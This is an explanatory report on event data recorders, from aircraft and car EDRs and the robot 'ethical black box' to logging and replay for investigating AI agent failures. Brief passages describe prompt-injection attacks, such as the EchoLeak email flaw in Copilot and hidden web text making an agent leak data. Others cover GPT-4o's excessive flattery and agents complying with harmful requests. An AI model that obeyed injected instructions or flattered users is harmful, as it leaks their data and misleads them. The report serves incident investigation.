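# Event data recorders for AI systems and whether incident investigation requires a black box

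## What is an event data recorder, and what would it mean for an AI system?

An event data recorder (EDR) is a unit in a road vehicle that saves a few seconds of data around a crash, so that investigators can work out what the vehicle and its driver were doing. Aircraft and trains carry recorders too. Since 2017, researchers have proposed equivalents for robots and, more recently, for software that uses an AI model to act on its own. Most people call all these recorders "black boxes", which is confusing because in AI the term usually means a system whose inner workings are hidden.

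The legal scholar Frank Pasquale distinguishes two meanings of "black box" in *The Black Box Society* (2015). It can be a recording device, like those in planes, trains and cars, or a system whose inputs and outputs can be observed without revealing how one becomes the other. Harvard Design Magazine's *black box* traces the name to the Royal Air Force's Bomber Command in the Second World War, where it meant the primitive computers that guided night raids. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician behind cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and animals), later applied it to any system known only by its inputs and outputs. Aviation kept the name for the flight recorder, which must be bright orange so that searchers can spot it in wreckage.

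Someone can therefore say without contradiction that an AI system is a black box and that it needs a black box. In what follows, a *recorder* is a device or software module that stores data about a system's operation for later investigation, and an *opaque model* is an AI model whose inner workings people cannot readily interpret. "Black box" appears only in names and quotations. Fitting a recorder to an opaque model does not make the model easier to interpret. Investigators gain a history of the model's inputs, its outputs and what happened next, but they may still be unable to explain why the model behaved as it did.

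### From airliners to robots

A series of crashes that nobody could at first explain led to the flight recorder. The de Havilland Comet was the first commercial jet airliner. Two Comets crashed in 1953, in Pakistan and India, with no survivors. Two more crashed off Italy the next year, and all passenger Comet 1s stopped flying. David Warren, a jet-fuel expert at the Aeronautical Research Laboratory in Melbourne, was one of the scientists investigating the crashes. He had seen the Minifon, a pocket machine that recorded sound on steel wire, at a trade fair. Imperial College London's *Obituary* of Warren quotes his reasoning that if a businessman on board had been using one, and searchers had found it in the wreckage, they could have played it back and known the cause.

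Warren and an instrument maker, Tych Mirfield, built a prototype that stored four hours of cockpit speech along with instrument readings, erasing the oldest speech as it recorded. Hardly anyone in Australia wanted it. The civil aviation department saw "little immediate use" for it, the air force predicted "more expletives than explanations", and the pilots' federation said that no plane would take off "with Big Brother listening". The pilots had a point, since a recorder meant for rare crashes also records every ordinary day at work. Erasing the older speech partly addressed this concern.

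Warren first won real backing in 1958, when a British visitor, Sir Robert Hardingham, saw a demonstration and had him sent to London. In 1960 an airliner crashed into the sea near Mackay in Queensland, killing everyone aboard. According to Defence Science and Technology Group's *David Warren*, the judge at the inquiry strongly recommended recorders for all airliners, and Australia became the first country to make cockpit voice recording compulsory. Others were also working on the problem, and Warren examined rival designs in North America on his way home from London. But later advocates appeal to the pattern in his story, where a mandate came only after years of indifference and another crash.

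Cars followed in 1974, when a US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration project put the first 1,000 devices, which were relatively primitive, on the road, according to *The Double Edged Sword that is the Event Data Recorder*. Duncan Bosworth of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, quoted by Museums Victoria, calls aircraft recorders the most critical evidence investigators can collect and says that finding one "usually" solves the mystery.

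### Winfield and Jirotka's proposal

In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics at the University of the West of England, and Marina Jirotka, a professor of human-centred computing at Oxford, proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder. It would continuously store sensor data and "relevant internal status data". Winfield, van Maris and colleagues explain in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022) that they call the recorder "ethical" because they think it would be irresponsible to deploy a social robot (one built to interact with people) without one.

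The design uses a deliberately simple model of a robot. Sensors take in data, a decision-making process uses it, and commands go out to actuators, the motors and other parts that move. The recorder collects time-stamped data from every stage: what the robot sensed, what its controller told the motors to do, the positions the motors actually reached, and what the robot decided, "ideally with the reasons for those decisions". Data may flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder cannot change the robot's behaviour. Winfield's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (Robohub, 2021) gives a sample entry for a small wheeled robot, containing a code for turning left, an angle of 40 degrees, and the reason, "avoid obstacle right".

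Much of the proposal's promise depends on that last field. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) applies the idea to robots with a separate module for ethical reasoning, and predicts that a log of the module's internal states before an accident would let an investigator discover "exactly why" the robot decided wrongly. This is plausible where programmers have written the rules, because the controller can log which rule it applied, but an opaque model has no such rule to log.

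The claim that investigators need a recorder has varied in strength. The 2017 abstract calls the recorder "critical" to discovering why and how a robot caused an accident. A month after presenting the paper, Winfield wrote in a blog post, *The case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), that without the device it will be "impossible to properly investigate robot accidents". In *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* (2019), Winfield described finding out what a robot was doing, and why, as "more or less impossible" without one, and proposed that the law should require recorders in all robots "and some AIs". The wording in the 2021 post is "all robots (and AIs)". The 2022 draft standard describes investigation without a recorder as "difficult, if not impossible".

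These versions of the claim need different evidence. One robot accident properly explained without a recorder would disprove the version in the 2017 blog post, but not the "critical" version. The "more or less impossible" version is the one worth testing, because it allows for an occasional lucky case but would be wrong if investigators regularly explained accidents without a recorder. It also covers both what the machine did and why it did it, and it may be true of one but not the other.

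The argument draws on aviation, but the analogy is imperfect. An airliner crash may leave no surviving witnesses and only wreckage on the seabed, so the recorder can be the only account of the last minutes. When a robot fails in someone's kitchen, investigators can usually interview people and take the machine apart. But a motor that turned the wrong way for half a second leaves no wreckage. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes a call by other researchers to extend the proposal to drones, robot mowers and medical devices that use AI.

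### What an investigation does

An accident investigation has to establish what happened, explain why, and recommend changes to prevent a repeat. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) works through an invented case in which an elderly woman, Rose, falls in her kitchen and her care robot fails to raise the alarm. A neighbour finds her, and a paramedic notices the robot moving about the flat with no apparent purpose.

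The investigators interview everyone involved and extract 24 hours of data from the recorder. The data show that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub of Rose's smart home, including at the time of the fall, and that its camera and navigation sensors were producing errors. It had asked for help aloud several times, but Rose probably did not understand the problem. The cleaner says she wiped the whole robot with disinfectant on her weekly visits, and the team concludes that this almost certainly damaged the sensors.

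The team identifies causes using why-because analysis, which links events in a graph and tests each link by asking whether the later event would have happened without the earlier one. The analysis shows that the robot did not cause the fall, and that the alarm bracelet Rose forgot to put on would not have helped, because its signal also went through the failed hub. The team recommends that the robot have a backup connection and report its faults to an engineer instead of to Rose, and that the cleaner stop using disinfectant on it.

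Proponents of the recorder wrote this story, so it cannot count as evidence that recorders are necessary, but it fairly illustrates how the evidence fits together. Without the recorder, the team would have known that the robot was wandering aimlessly but not that its connection had been dropping, and they needed the cleaner to explain the faulty sensors. The same research programme later staged accidents with volunteers. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which the investigators again weighed witness testimony alongside the logged data.

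All this is a *safety investigation*, which differs from a lawsuit in purpose and rules. A lawsuit has opposing sides, and a court decides who is liable and for how much. ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), the international standard for air accident investigation, makes prevention the sole objective and excludes apportioning blame or liability. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in its 2022 rules, describes its inquiries as fact-finding proceedings "with no adverse parties". Manufacturers and operators may lend the Board their technical staff, who know the machine best, but they may not send lawyers or anyone who represents claimants or insurers. Airlines and hospitals keep a similar separation internally because, as Winfield and colleagues point out, people report problems openly when they know that the information will not be used against them in a disciplinary hearing.

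The 2017 proposal is in tension with this separation. Winfield and Jirotka wanted the recorder both to help discover causes and to be an essential part of "establishing accountability and responsibility". One log can serve both purposes, but a company that expects its log to be used against it in court has a reason to record less.

Investigators study near misses as well as incidents. For AI systems, an *incident* is an event in which a system's operation led to harm. A *near miss* is an event in which a safety-relevant failure came to light but no harm followed, such as when a badly specified maintenance procedure forces a pilot to abandon a take-off. (The NTSB distinguishes between the two less sharply and also uses "accident" for incidents and mishaps.) Near misses offer lessons without the harm, but they leave no wreckage and few people remember them, so a recorder may help most with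 them.

Public databases of AI incidents can't substitute for an event data recorder, because they mostly collect news and other public reports. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) compares four of them and finds that only the AI Incident Database has fields for a system's autonomy and the causes of the failure, and those fields are optional. A reader of the other three may learn that harm occurred, and often how severe it was, but not how the system came to cause it.

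### The parts of an AI agent

Rose's robot had a body. Much of the AI that investigators will now have to deal with has none, and its parts need names.

A *model* is a very large mathematical function with numerical settings that developers determine by training it on data. Language models work on *tokens*, pieces of text about as long as a short word or part of a longer one. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same input can lead to different outputs, and rerunning it may not reproduce a failure.

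A model alone only produces output. An *AI agent* is a model connected to tools so that it can act over many steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives memory, a computer interface and web browsers as examples of tools, and uses "scaffolding" to mean the tools and the code that connects them to the model. Here, *scaffold* means the ordinary software around the model that assembles its inputs, runs its tools and passes on its outputs.

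Suppose an office worker asks an agent to delete duplicate invoices from a shared folder. The scaffold combines the standing instructions of the company that built the agent, the worker's request and a list of available tools into an input for the model. The model first writes a *reasoning trace*, also called the chain of thought, in which it works towards an answer. Then it writes a *tool call*, a short structured request that names a tool and what to do with it, for instance to list the files in the folder. The scaffold runs the tool and adds the result to the input, and the cycle repeats. Some cycles later the scaffold deletes forty files, a few of which turn out to be the only copies.

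The request may have been ambiguous. The scaffold may have cut the file list short before the model received it, or one of the invoices may have contained text that the model took for an instruction. The model may also have mistaken two different invoices for the same one. The same files would be missing in every case, so a record of the model's answers alone would not show which of these happened. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes a similar point about prevention. It says that an agent's safety depends on its prompts, tools and environment as well as on its model, and that agents often comply with harmful requests that the same model would refuse as a chatbot. For investigators, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) asks for activity logs (time-ordered records of inputs, outputs and tool calls), documentation of the system and access to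 it, and information about the tools.

Much of Winfield and Jirotka's scheme carries over to such an agent. Inputs replace sensor data, and tool calls replace motor commands. Both pass through the scaffold, which can log them without disturbing the model. The reasoning trace would have to fill the field for the reason behind a decision, but it is a doubtful fit because it is more output from the same opaque model and may not reflect what produced the action.

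Unlike an aircraft recorder, a software recorder needs no fireproof casing, but someone, possibly an intruder or the company under investigation, could delete or rewrite its contents. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) therefore proposes a tamper-evident log for agents that use tools, one that makes later changes detectable. Testing so far is limited and has mostly used synthetic workloads, with five real traces from a coding agent to check the overhead of recording. The investigation drills used simulated failures and the designers' own questions, and no independent investigator has yet used the recorder on a real failure.

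## How do recorders in vehicles and robots work?

Recorders for AI agents are still prototypes, but almost every new car sold in the United States has an event data recorder (EDR). It continuously records the car's movement and the driver's use of the controls, overwriting old data, and saves the record only in a crash or near-crash. Robots have no standard recorder, and the 2022 draft standard for an ethical black box takes a different approach from the EDR.

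### Inside a car's recorder

*Event Data Recorders* (2024), a rule from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes how a vehicle's event data recorder (EDR) writes readings during a drive into a buffer, a small temporary memory that holds one record. New readings replace the oldest, so the EDR keeps no data from an uneventful trip.

The EDR keeps the data only if the airbags inflate or the car's speed changes abruptly enough. Part 563, the US regulation on EDRs, sets the threshold at a change of 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. Full braking changes an ordinary car's speed by only about 5 km/h in that time, so an emergency stop just short of a pedestrian normally leaves no record.

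When the car crosses the threshold, the EDR continues to collect readings through the impact and then writes the whole record to permanent memory, which keeps data without power. The crash may have cut off the battery, so the EDR runs on one or more capacitors, which must store enough energy to finish the transfer. If the airbags inflated, the EDR must also lock the record so that a later collision cannot overwrite it.

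An investigator then downloads the data with a special tool. Manufacturers whose EDRs fall under Part 563 must make one commercially available, so an outside expert can read the record without asking the carmaker for a copy. Downloading leaves the original intact, so a second investigator can download it again. The data must survive the standard frontal and side crash tests, but these don't involve fire. A UN working group on vehicle recorders discussed fire-resistant storage in February 2026 without reaching a decision, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation.

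Part 563 lists 15 data elements that every EDR it covers must record. Several describe the crash, including how much the car's speed changed, how quickly it changed, and how long the front airbags took to deploy. Others record whether the driver's seat belt was buckled, the number of impacts and ignition cycles, and whether the EDR finished writing its data. Only three are recorded throughout the seconds before the crash: the car's speed, the position of the accelerator or throttle, and whether the brake was on. Manufacturers may also record engine speed, steering input, and the activity of the anti-lock brakes and stability control, but must do so in the rule's format.

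Investigators can learn a lot from a few recorded entries. If the recorder shows the accelerator fully pressed and the brake off, the driver may have pressed the wrong pedal. But the brake entry shows only whether the brake was on, not how hard the driver pressed it. The accelerator entry shows the position that the car's electronics registered, which could be wrong if a sensor was faulty.

### Why five seconds became twenty

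Part 563 originally called for five seconds of pre-crash data. NHTSA had proposed eight in 2004 but shortened the period after public comments, because it worried that too much data could overload the EDR's processor and the record would be lost. In 2015 Congress ordered a study of how long the recording should be, and NHTSA hired Virginia Tech researchers to do it. Their EDR Duration Study covered rear-end, intersection and road-departure crashes, which together make up about 70% of passenger-vehicle crashes and involve relatively long manoeuvres.

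In the first phase, the researchers used a national database of crash investigations to estimate how often five seconds of recording was too short. The recorders often missed the start of the driver's attempt to avoid the crash, especially the start of evasive steering. An investigator may then see that the car was swerving but not how early the driver reacted.

In the second phase, the researchers examined how long a recording would need to be. To time drivers' actions beyond the five-second limit, they used two naturalistic driving studies, in which volunteers make their everyday trips in cars fitted with instruments. One was Virginia Tech's own 100-car study from 2002, and the other came from a national highway research programme.

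| Type of crash | Crashes in which five seconds missed the start of steering | Median length of driver's actions | Length that covers 90% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 80% | 4.5 s | 12.3 s |
| Intersection | 64% | 12.6–15.1 s | 16.0–18.6 s |
| Road departure | 88% | 3.2 s | 6.0 s |

NHTSA chose 20 seconds because that covers at least 90% of cases for each of the three types. Intersections account for most of the increase, since the driver must approach and then cross them. The upper figures in the table are for roads seven lanes wide. Without intersections, 12.3 seconds would have been enough. The longer record can include a car running a red light from start to finish, but investigators need another source to establish the colour of the light.

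The case for recording 20 seconds is much stronger for intersections than for road departures, where the results of the two phases seem to conflict. The first phase found that EDRs missed the start of steering in 88% of road-departure crashes, yet half of the road-departure events in the second phase lasted 3.2 seconds or less, which should fit easily into a five-second recording. But the second phase timed drivers who drifted out of their lane and recovered, and drivers who crash may behave differently.

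The new rule, with which most manufacturers must comply from September 2027, also raises the sampling rate from two readings a second (2 Hz) to ten (10 Hz). For each data element, that gives:

- **Old rule:** 5 seconds × 2 readings a second = about 10 readings
- **New rule:** 20 seconds × 10 readings a second = about 200 readings

A car travelling at 108 km/h covers 15 metres between readings under the old rule and 3 metres under the new one. Readings half a second apart can miss a brief press of the brake or fail to show whether the driver braked before or after steering. In March 2026 the UN working group also chose 10 Hz over 2 Hz for its next EDR rules, although industry objected to the burden.

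A longer recording is also useful when a car alerts its driver to pay attention or take over. Britain's Department for Transport showed the same group a collision sequence from an NTSB investigation. The first alert lasted five seconds and the second lasted eight, followed by a third for the driver to put their hands on the wheel. A five-second recording would have begun after the first alert ended.

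### What an EDR misses in an automated car

Suppose a car hits a pedestrian while an automated driving system is in control, and the EDR shows steady speed and no braking. The system may have failed to detect the pedestrian, detected them but predicted that they would stay on the kerb, or sent a braking command that the brakes did not carry out. Even two hundred readings of the same speed would not help an investigator tell which of these happened.

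The standard EDR elements describe what the car did and the state of its controls. If a human was driving, investigators can often learn the rest by asking the driver what they saw and why they didn't brake. *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), a recommended practice from the engineering body SAE International, points out that with no human driver, the automated system "could be the only witness" of a collision.

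EDRs do not record sound or video. *UN Regulation No 160* (2021), the UN Economic Commission for Europe's international rule on car EDRs, also leaves out the location, date and time of the crash and any information about the driver. This protects privacy but makes the record harder to match with street camera footage or another computer's log.

Industry has drawn up a much longer list for driverless vehicles. SAE's *Best Practice for Data Collection for Automated Driving System Dedicated Vehicles* recommends recording 39 data elements to help investigators establish what the automated system "saw" and "did" and which technical factors contributed to the event.

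### The recorder for automated driving

The UN's solution is a separate recorder, the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). UN News (2026) reports that new global rules on automated driving require vehicles to have one. UNECE announced the adoption of these rules on 24 June 2026. They consist of UN Regulation No. 185 and a parallel global technical regulation under another treaty. No. 185 has not taken effect yet, because countries have six months from 30 July to object, according to United Nations (2026).

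The DSSAD's jobs include logging time-stamped events. UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document* (April 2026) lists events such as someone switching the automated system on or off, and the vehicle leaving its operational design domain, the roads and conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system. It also lists fallback responses, such as stopping on the hard shoulder when the system can't safely continue. These entries alone can settle whether a human or the software was driving. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research company TRL, adds that investigators can use them to check whether the system followed the right fallback procedure, and can use logs of its braking, lights and signals to study how it dealt with other road users.

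When a trigger such as a collision occurs, the DSSAD also saves a time series, a run of closely spaced readings of the vehicle's motion and sensor data. In February 2026 the working group agreed on definitions for "detected objects", the things around the vehicle that the automated system has picked out. Two months later, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a correction to the draft regulation, also made images mandatory, from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after. These details come from the drafting stage, and the final intervals may differ because UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) lists further changes to the recording specifications before the June vote.

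Images and the system's list of detected objects are most useful together. If a pedestrian is visible in the images but missing from the list, the system probably failed to detect them. If the pedestrian is in both, investigators can look at what the system predicted or planned, or at the brakes. They can't make this comparison with an EDR. But even a correct list of objects wouldn't explain why the software didn't stop the vehicle.

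It may not always be possible to make a meaningful list of objects, either. Some newer cars use a single AI model for everything from interpreting the camera images to choosing what to do. In October 2026 Japan told a UN working group that such "end-to-end" systems give limited visibility into how they reach decisions and that their behaviour is hard to reproduce, which together make it difficult to find the root cause of an accident. Its paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, proposes that regulators consider special requirements for these systems. An end-to-end model needn't base its decisions on a separate list of objects. A manufacturer could train it to produce one for the recorder, but investigators would then have to ask whether the list had much to do with how the car drove.

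The DSSAD also needs a good trigger, which is hard to find for lorries. A lorry can hit a cyclist and barely slow down. *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), by OICA and CLEPA, which represent vehicle makers and parts suppliers, argues that sudden deceleration, the activation of a safety system and the vehicle's last stop are all unreliable signs of a crash. It adds that sudden deceleration would set off recordings too often for a system that has to store them for months. OICA and CLEPA prefer a trigger based on a collision that the automated system detects, alongside a second trigger that is either the airbag system or something new and independent. The industry has an interest in recording less, but the second trigger also makes sense for safety, because a recorder that relied only on the automated system would save no time series of a collision that the system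 failed to detect.

Near misses are harder still, because there is no impact to detect. The working group postponed them to a second phase, and in March 2026 its members were still trying to clarify what a near miss was and how recording one would improve safety.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the March draft of the global technical regulation, describes protections against unauthorised access to the recorded data and manipulation of it, and a requirement that the data be retrievable through an electronic interface. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* specifies an interface that follows a publicly available standard, and allows manufacturers to store the data in the vehicle or elsewhere. Remote storage could save the record from a fire, but only if the vehicle sent the data before the crash destroyed its connection.

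### A draft standard for robots

The draft standard that Winfield and colleagues published in 2022 sets out a format for the ethical black box as a software module, which can run inside a robot's controller or on another computer connected to it. The module stores three types of record:

- **Meta data:** one record that identifies the robot, its manufacturer, the recorder and a responsible person, with contact details.
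- **Data data:** one record that works as an index, with the number of stored records, the dates and times of the oldest and newest, and the place where the next one will go.
- **Robot data:** a long series of records of what the robot sensed, did and decided.

Besides the requested and actual motor positions, a robot data record can hold battery level, touch and infrared sensor readings, sound clips, camera images, and text commands with the robot's replies. It can also hold the state of the wifi connection, where investigators would have found the dropped connection in Rose's case. It records a decision as a four-digit code followed by a reason in words.

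The draft's example shows how an investigator could check such a reason. A small wheeled robot logs decision 0020, "obstacle detected", as it turns left. At that moment, two of its eight infrared sensors read 0.23 and 0.15 while the other six read 0.05, which is consistent with the logged reason. If all eight had read 0.05, the investigator would have had grounds to suspect the sensors or the program.

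However, almost all of this is optional, so a recorder could comply with the draft and still be nearly useless after an accident. Every record must have labels, times and a checksum, but a robot data record doesn't have to contain anything about what the robot sensed, did or decided. The reason may be blank, and manufacturers or operators choose what each decision code means, so an investigator would also need their list of codes.

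The module has a fixed number of slots for robot data. When they are all full, it overwrites the oldest record. A car's EDR also discards old data, but it saves and locks a record after a serious crash. The draft standard has no trigger or lock, so a robot that goes on working after an accident will eventually erase the evidence unless someone stops it or copies the data in time. However, the recorder can also capture quiet failures and near misses that would not reach a trigger threshold, and its history can be much longer than 20 seconds.

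The length of the longer record depends mainly on the camera. By default, the draft suggests recording motors and short-range sensors every two seconds and an image every ten, and logging commands as they occur. That produces 43,200 sensor records and 8,640 images a day. At 307,200 bytes per image, the size in the draft's example, a day's images take up about 2.7 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. Manufacturers could therefore keep several days of data at little cost, though few people would want someone else to have several days of images from inside their home.

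A two-second interval between readings is twenty times as long as the interval in the new American EDR rule. The recorder could miss a motor turning the wrong way for half a second. The draft permits faster sampling, which a recorder for a robot that lifts or supports people would probably need.

Each record ends with a checksum, a short value computed from the record's contents. If the memory corrupts a record, the checksum will almost certainly no longer match. The checksum offers little protection against someone who alters the record on purpose, because they can compute a new one. The specification was published as version 0.1, with a request for comments, and its checksum field is too short. It specifies a 64-bit checksum, which takes sixteen hexadecimal characters to write, but leaves room for only eight.

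The authors also hoped that a robot could use its recorder to answer a user who asks "Why did you just do that?" They admit in a footnote that this would break their one-way rule, because the robot would have to read the log.

### Staged accidents

Winfield and colleagues wrote the draft as part of RoboTIPS, a British research project on responsible robotics. The project also staged mock accidents, including the exoskeleton accident, to develop the recorder and the investigation process together. In that trial, one volunteer wore the exoskeleton, a mechanical frame that goes over the arms and torso. Other volunteers played the investigators, interviewed the wearer and the witnesses, and then compared the testimony with the log.

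The published account describes how the exercise ran, which is useful for setting up similar investigations, but it doesn't measure how much the log added to the interviews. The researchers also had a stake in the outcome, since they were testing their own recorder. Staged accidents would suit a stricter test, because the organisers know the true cause in advance. They could let every team of investigators interview the witnesses, give the log to only some teams, and compare how often each group found the cause.

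## What has to be recorded to reconstruct what an AI agent did?

US rules set a list of data elements for EDRs, but AI agents have no settled equivalent. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan work towards one by sorting the possible causes of a failure into three groups and listing the records needed to test for each.

- **System factors** are the developer's choices: the training data and feedback, the training method, the scaffold, and the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. In May 2025 a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations.
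- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular task and its surroundings. The request may be vague, a tool may be out of order or have more access than it needs, or a web page may contain false information or hidden instructions.
- **Cognitive errors** are faults in what the agent did with its inputs. It may overlook something relevant, misjudge its significance, choose a bad course of action, or carry out a good one badly. The word "cognitive" classifies visible behaviour here and doesn't imply that agents think as people do.

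One failure can involve all three. If hidden text on a web page gets an agent to send private data to a stranger, the text is a contextual factor, the scaffold's failure to filter it is a system factor, and the agent's compliance is a cognitive error. Separating them helps because different people can fix them. The developer can improve the filter, while the company that uses the agent can block the site.

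| Record | Causes it helps to test |
|---|---|
| User's request, and outside information such as emails and web pages | Contextual |
| Each tool's version, permissions, state and errors | Contextual |
| Scaffold logs, system documentation and change logs | System |
| Reasoning traces, outputs, actions and timestamps | All three |
| Settings, and access to the same version of the model | All three, mainly by running the system again |

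No record in the table is specific to cognitive errors. Investigators will often have to identify these errors by ruling out other causes, so they need records about versions and tools as well as the agent's output.

Even with full access to a system, its developer may not be able to determine why it failed. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI could examine the complete system, but could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, "may have played a part" in combination.

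Outsiders have much less to go on. EchoLeak, for example, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Security researchers reported the flaw in 2025 and Microsoft fixed it. The public advisories show that the scaffold let the malicious instructions in and the confidential data out, but they don't explain how its defences worked or what kinds of email would get past them.

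They also leave open whether the model mistook the hidden text for a request from the user, or recognised that it wasn't one and complied anyway. The first fault calls for separating the user's words more clearly from everyone else's, and the second for a model that refuses such instructions. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the agent's outputs and its reasoning trace to determine which fault occurred. They would also need the change logs for Copilot's defences to tell whether the patch removed the cause or only blocked some examples of it.

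### A wrong payment, line by line

Suppose Priya, who works in a company's accounts department, asks an agent to pay the September invoice from a supplier called Harlow Printing. The agent sends the right amount, £4,800, to the wrong account. Two weeks later Harlow calls to ask where its money is. A simplified version of the log might look like this:

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1 | Model version; scaffold version 3.2; sampling settings |
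| 2 | Full input to the model: standing instructions, Priya's request, list of tools |
| 3 | Tool call: look up Harlow Printing. Reply: one match, account ending 4417, and a note to confirm any change of bank details by phone |
| 4 | Tool call: open the September invoice. Reply: £4,800 due, "we have changed banks, please pay the account ending 9082" |
| 5 | Full input to the model for the next step: line 2 and both replies, but the supplier's entry stops before the note |
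| 6 | Reasoning trace: the invoice has newer bank details, so use those |
| 7 | Tool call requested: pay £4,800 to the account ending 9082. Permission check: allowed with one human approval |
| 8 | Approval by Tom, four seconds after the request reached his screen, which showed the supplier and the amount |
| 9 | Payment tool runs. Bank's reply: £4,800 paid to the account ending 9082 |

An investigator might start with the bank's reply in line 9. It matches the request in line 7, which rules out a payment tool that misdirected a correct instruction. Line 3 rules out a wrong account number in the supplier database and confusion between two suppliers with similar names. Line 4 contains the number that the agent used, so the model did not invent it or miscopy a digit. The investigator can't tell from the log whether Harlow really sent that invoice, but can find out with a phone call.

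Comparing lines 3 and 5 shows that the supplier database returned a note about confirming new bank details, but the scaffold cut it off before the model received it. An investigator with only the tool replies would have concluded that the model ignored a warning, and one with only the model's input would not have known there was a warning. A recorder therefore has to save what each tool returned and, separately, what the scaffold passed to the model.

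The investigator can use line 1 to find the change log for version 3.2, which might show that a developer had shortened the limit on tool replies the day before. The sampling settings don't rule out any explanation by themselves, but the investigator needs them for a rerun. Line 2 shows that Priya did not type the wrong account number, and that the standing instructions contained no other rule about changed bank details. The reasoning trace in line 6 fits this explanation, although it may not reflect what caused the payment.

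Line 7 shows that the agent did not bypass its permissions. *Agentao* (2026), which describes a scaffold, specifies a permission entry for every tool call an agent attempts, and further entries for the start and end of each call that runs, so the record includes refused attempts. The investigator would want to know if the agent had tried two other accounts before this one, even though those attempts moved no money.

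The company's bank statement would have shown only the outcome. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues make the same criticism of tests that report only whether an agent passed or failed. They analyzed the logs from an airline customer-service test and found failures that the scores did not show.

### What the approver saw

Line 8 shows that a person approved the payment, but Tom could not have caught the error from a screen without an account number. What the screen showed matters as much here as his name, and a recorder could easily omit it. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), a security standard from OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security, requires audit logs to capture the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome. Lines 7 to 9 would include all four even if nobody had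 recorded what Tom saw.

Some companies don't even record the approver's name. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that installed Langfuse, an open-source logging tool for AI applications. Its staff could then trace calls to the model and diagnose errors, but the log identified only the organisation using the service, not the individual who had checked a result. To record that person, the company would have had to change its login and logging systems, and it might have faced privacy objections.

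*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures are breakdowns between people and AI, which a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors will miss. People may be unclear about what the system is for, delegate too much to it, or fail to correct a misunderstanding. The paper proposes recording when authority passed between a person and the system, the system's intended and actual roles, when someone checked its work, how people tried to correct mistakes, and who was responsible for the final decision.

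In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares. A transcript was enough to show that the advice was wrong, but not who at the airline, if anyone, was responsible for checking what the chatbot told passengers.

The gap is real, but some of the proposed fields require a judgement. Software can easily record that Tom took four seconds and that his screen had no account number, but to record that the agent was the real decision-maker and Tom a formality, someone must first reach that conclusion. It would be safer to record what people saw and did, and leave the interpretation to investigators. The paper's other example is an invented hiring process, so we don't yet know whether the extra fields would help anyone find more causes. It is hard to dispute the weaker claim in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026)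 that a log can meet a legal duty to record events without giving any evidence that effective oversight was possible.

### Replay

The nine lines don't show whether the agent would have paid the right account if the scaffold had passed on the note. To find out, an investigator can put the note back into line 5 and run the same version of the model again. Running the same version of a system on recorded inputs with one deliberate change is called *replay*, and it applies the test from why-because analysis.

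"Replay" can also mean playing back stored responses instead of running the model again. *NovaFabric* (2026), a paper about a recorder for AI agents, describes a mode that does this. The result is the same every time because the model never runs. Playback helps people follow what happened, but it can't test an explanation.

A fully live rerun has other problems, because someone may have corrected the supplier's entry since the accident, and a payment agent with working tools might pay the invoice a second time. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, describes a controlled alternative in which the agent receives recorded tool replies. This works until the agent does something the original agent didn't. With the note restored, for example, it might try to message Priya, and the log would contain no reply from her. The investigator needs a rule for such cases before starting.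 *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for running a newer model on old cases, which would also be an easy way to check whether an upgrade had fixed a fault.

Agents often make different tool calls when they repeat a task, even if the tools always give the same reply to the same request. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) tested this in July 2026 by running 100 invented financial cases three times each on GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Across the 570 of 600 runs that met the conditions for comparison, the final decisions agreed 94–95% of the time, but the full sequences of tool calls, with their inputs and results, agreed only 45–52% of the time. Agreement is the share of runs that match the most common result. With three runs it can't fall below 33%, so the tool calls were less consistent than 45–52% suggests.

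In one case, all three runs of Claude Sonnet 5 used the same four tools in the same order and reached the same decision. But one run searched the history of earlier fixes with a slightly different phrase and found nothing, while the other two found an entry covering 50 earlier cases. An investigator who compared only the decisions or the tool names would have considered the runs a perfect replay.

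### Why the same input can give different outputs

Random sampling is the simplest reason a rerun can differ from the original run. The software picks each token using pseudo-random numbers, which a computer generates from a starting value called a *seed*. An investigator who knows the seed can repeat the same picks. The *temperature* controls how much chance enters the choice. Setting it to zero should remove the need for a seed, because the software then always picks the most probable token.

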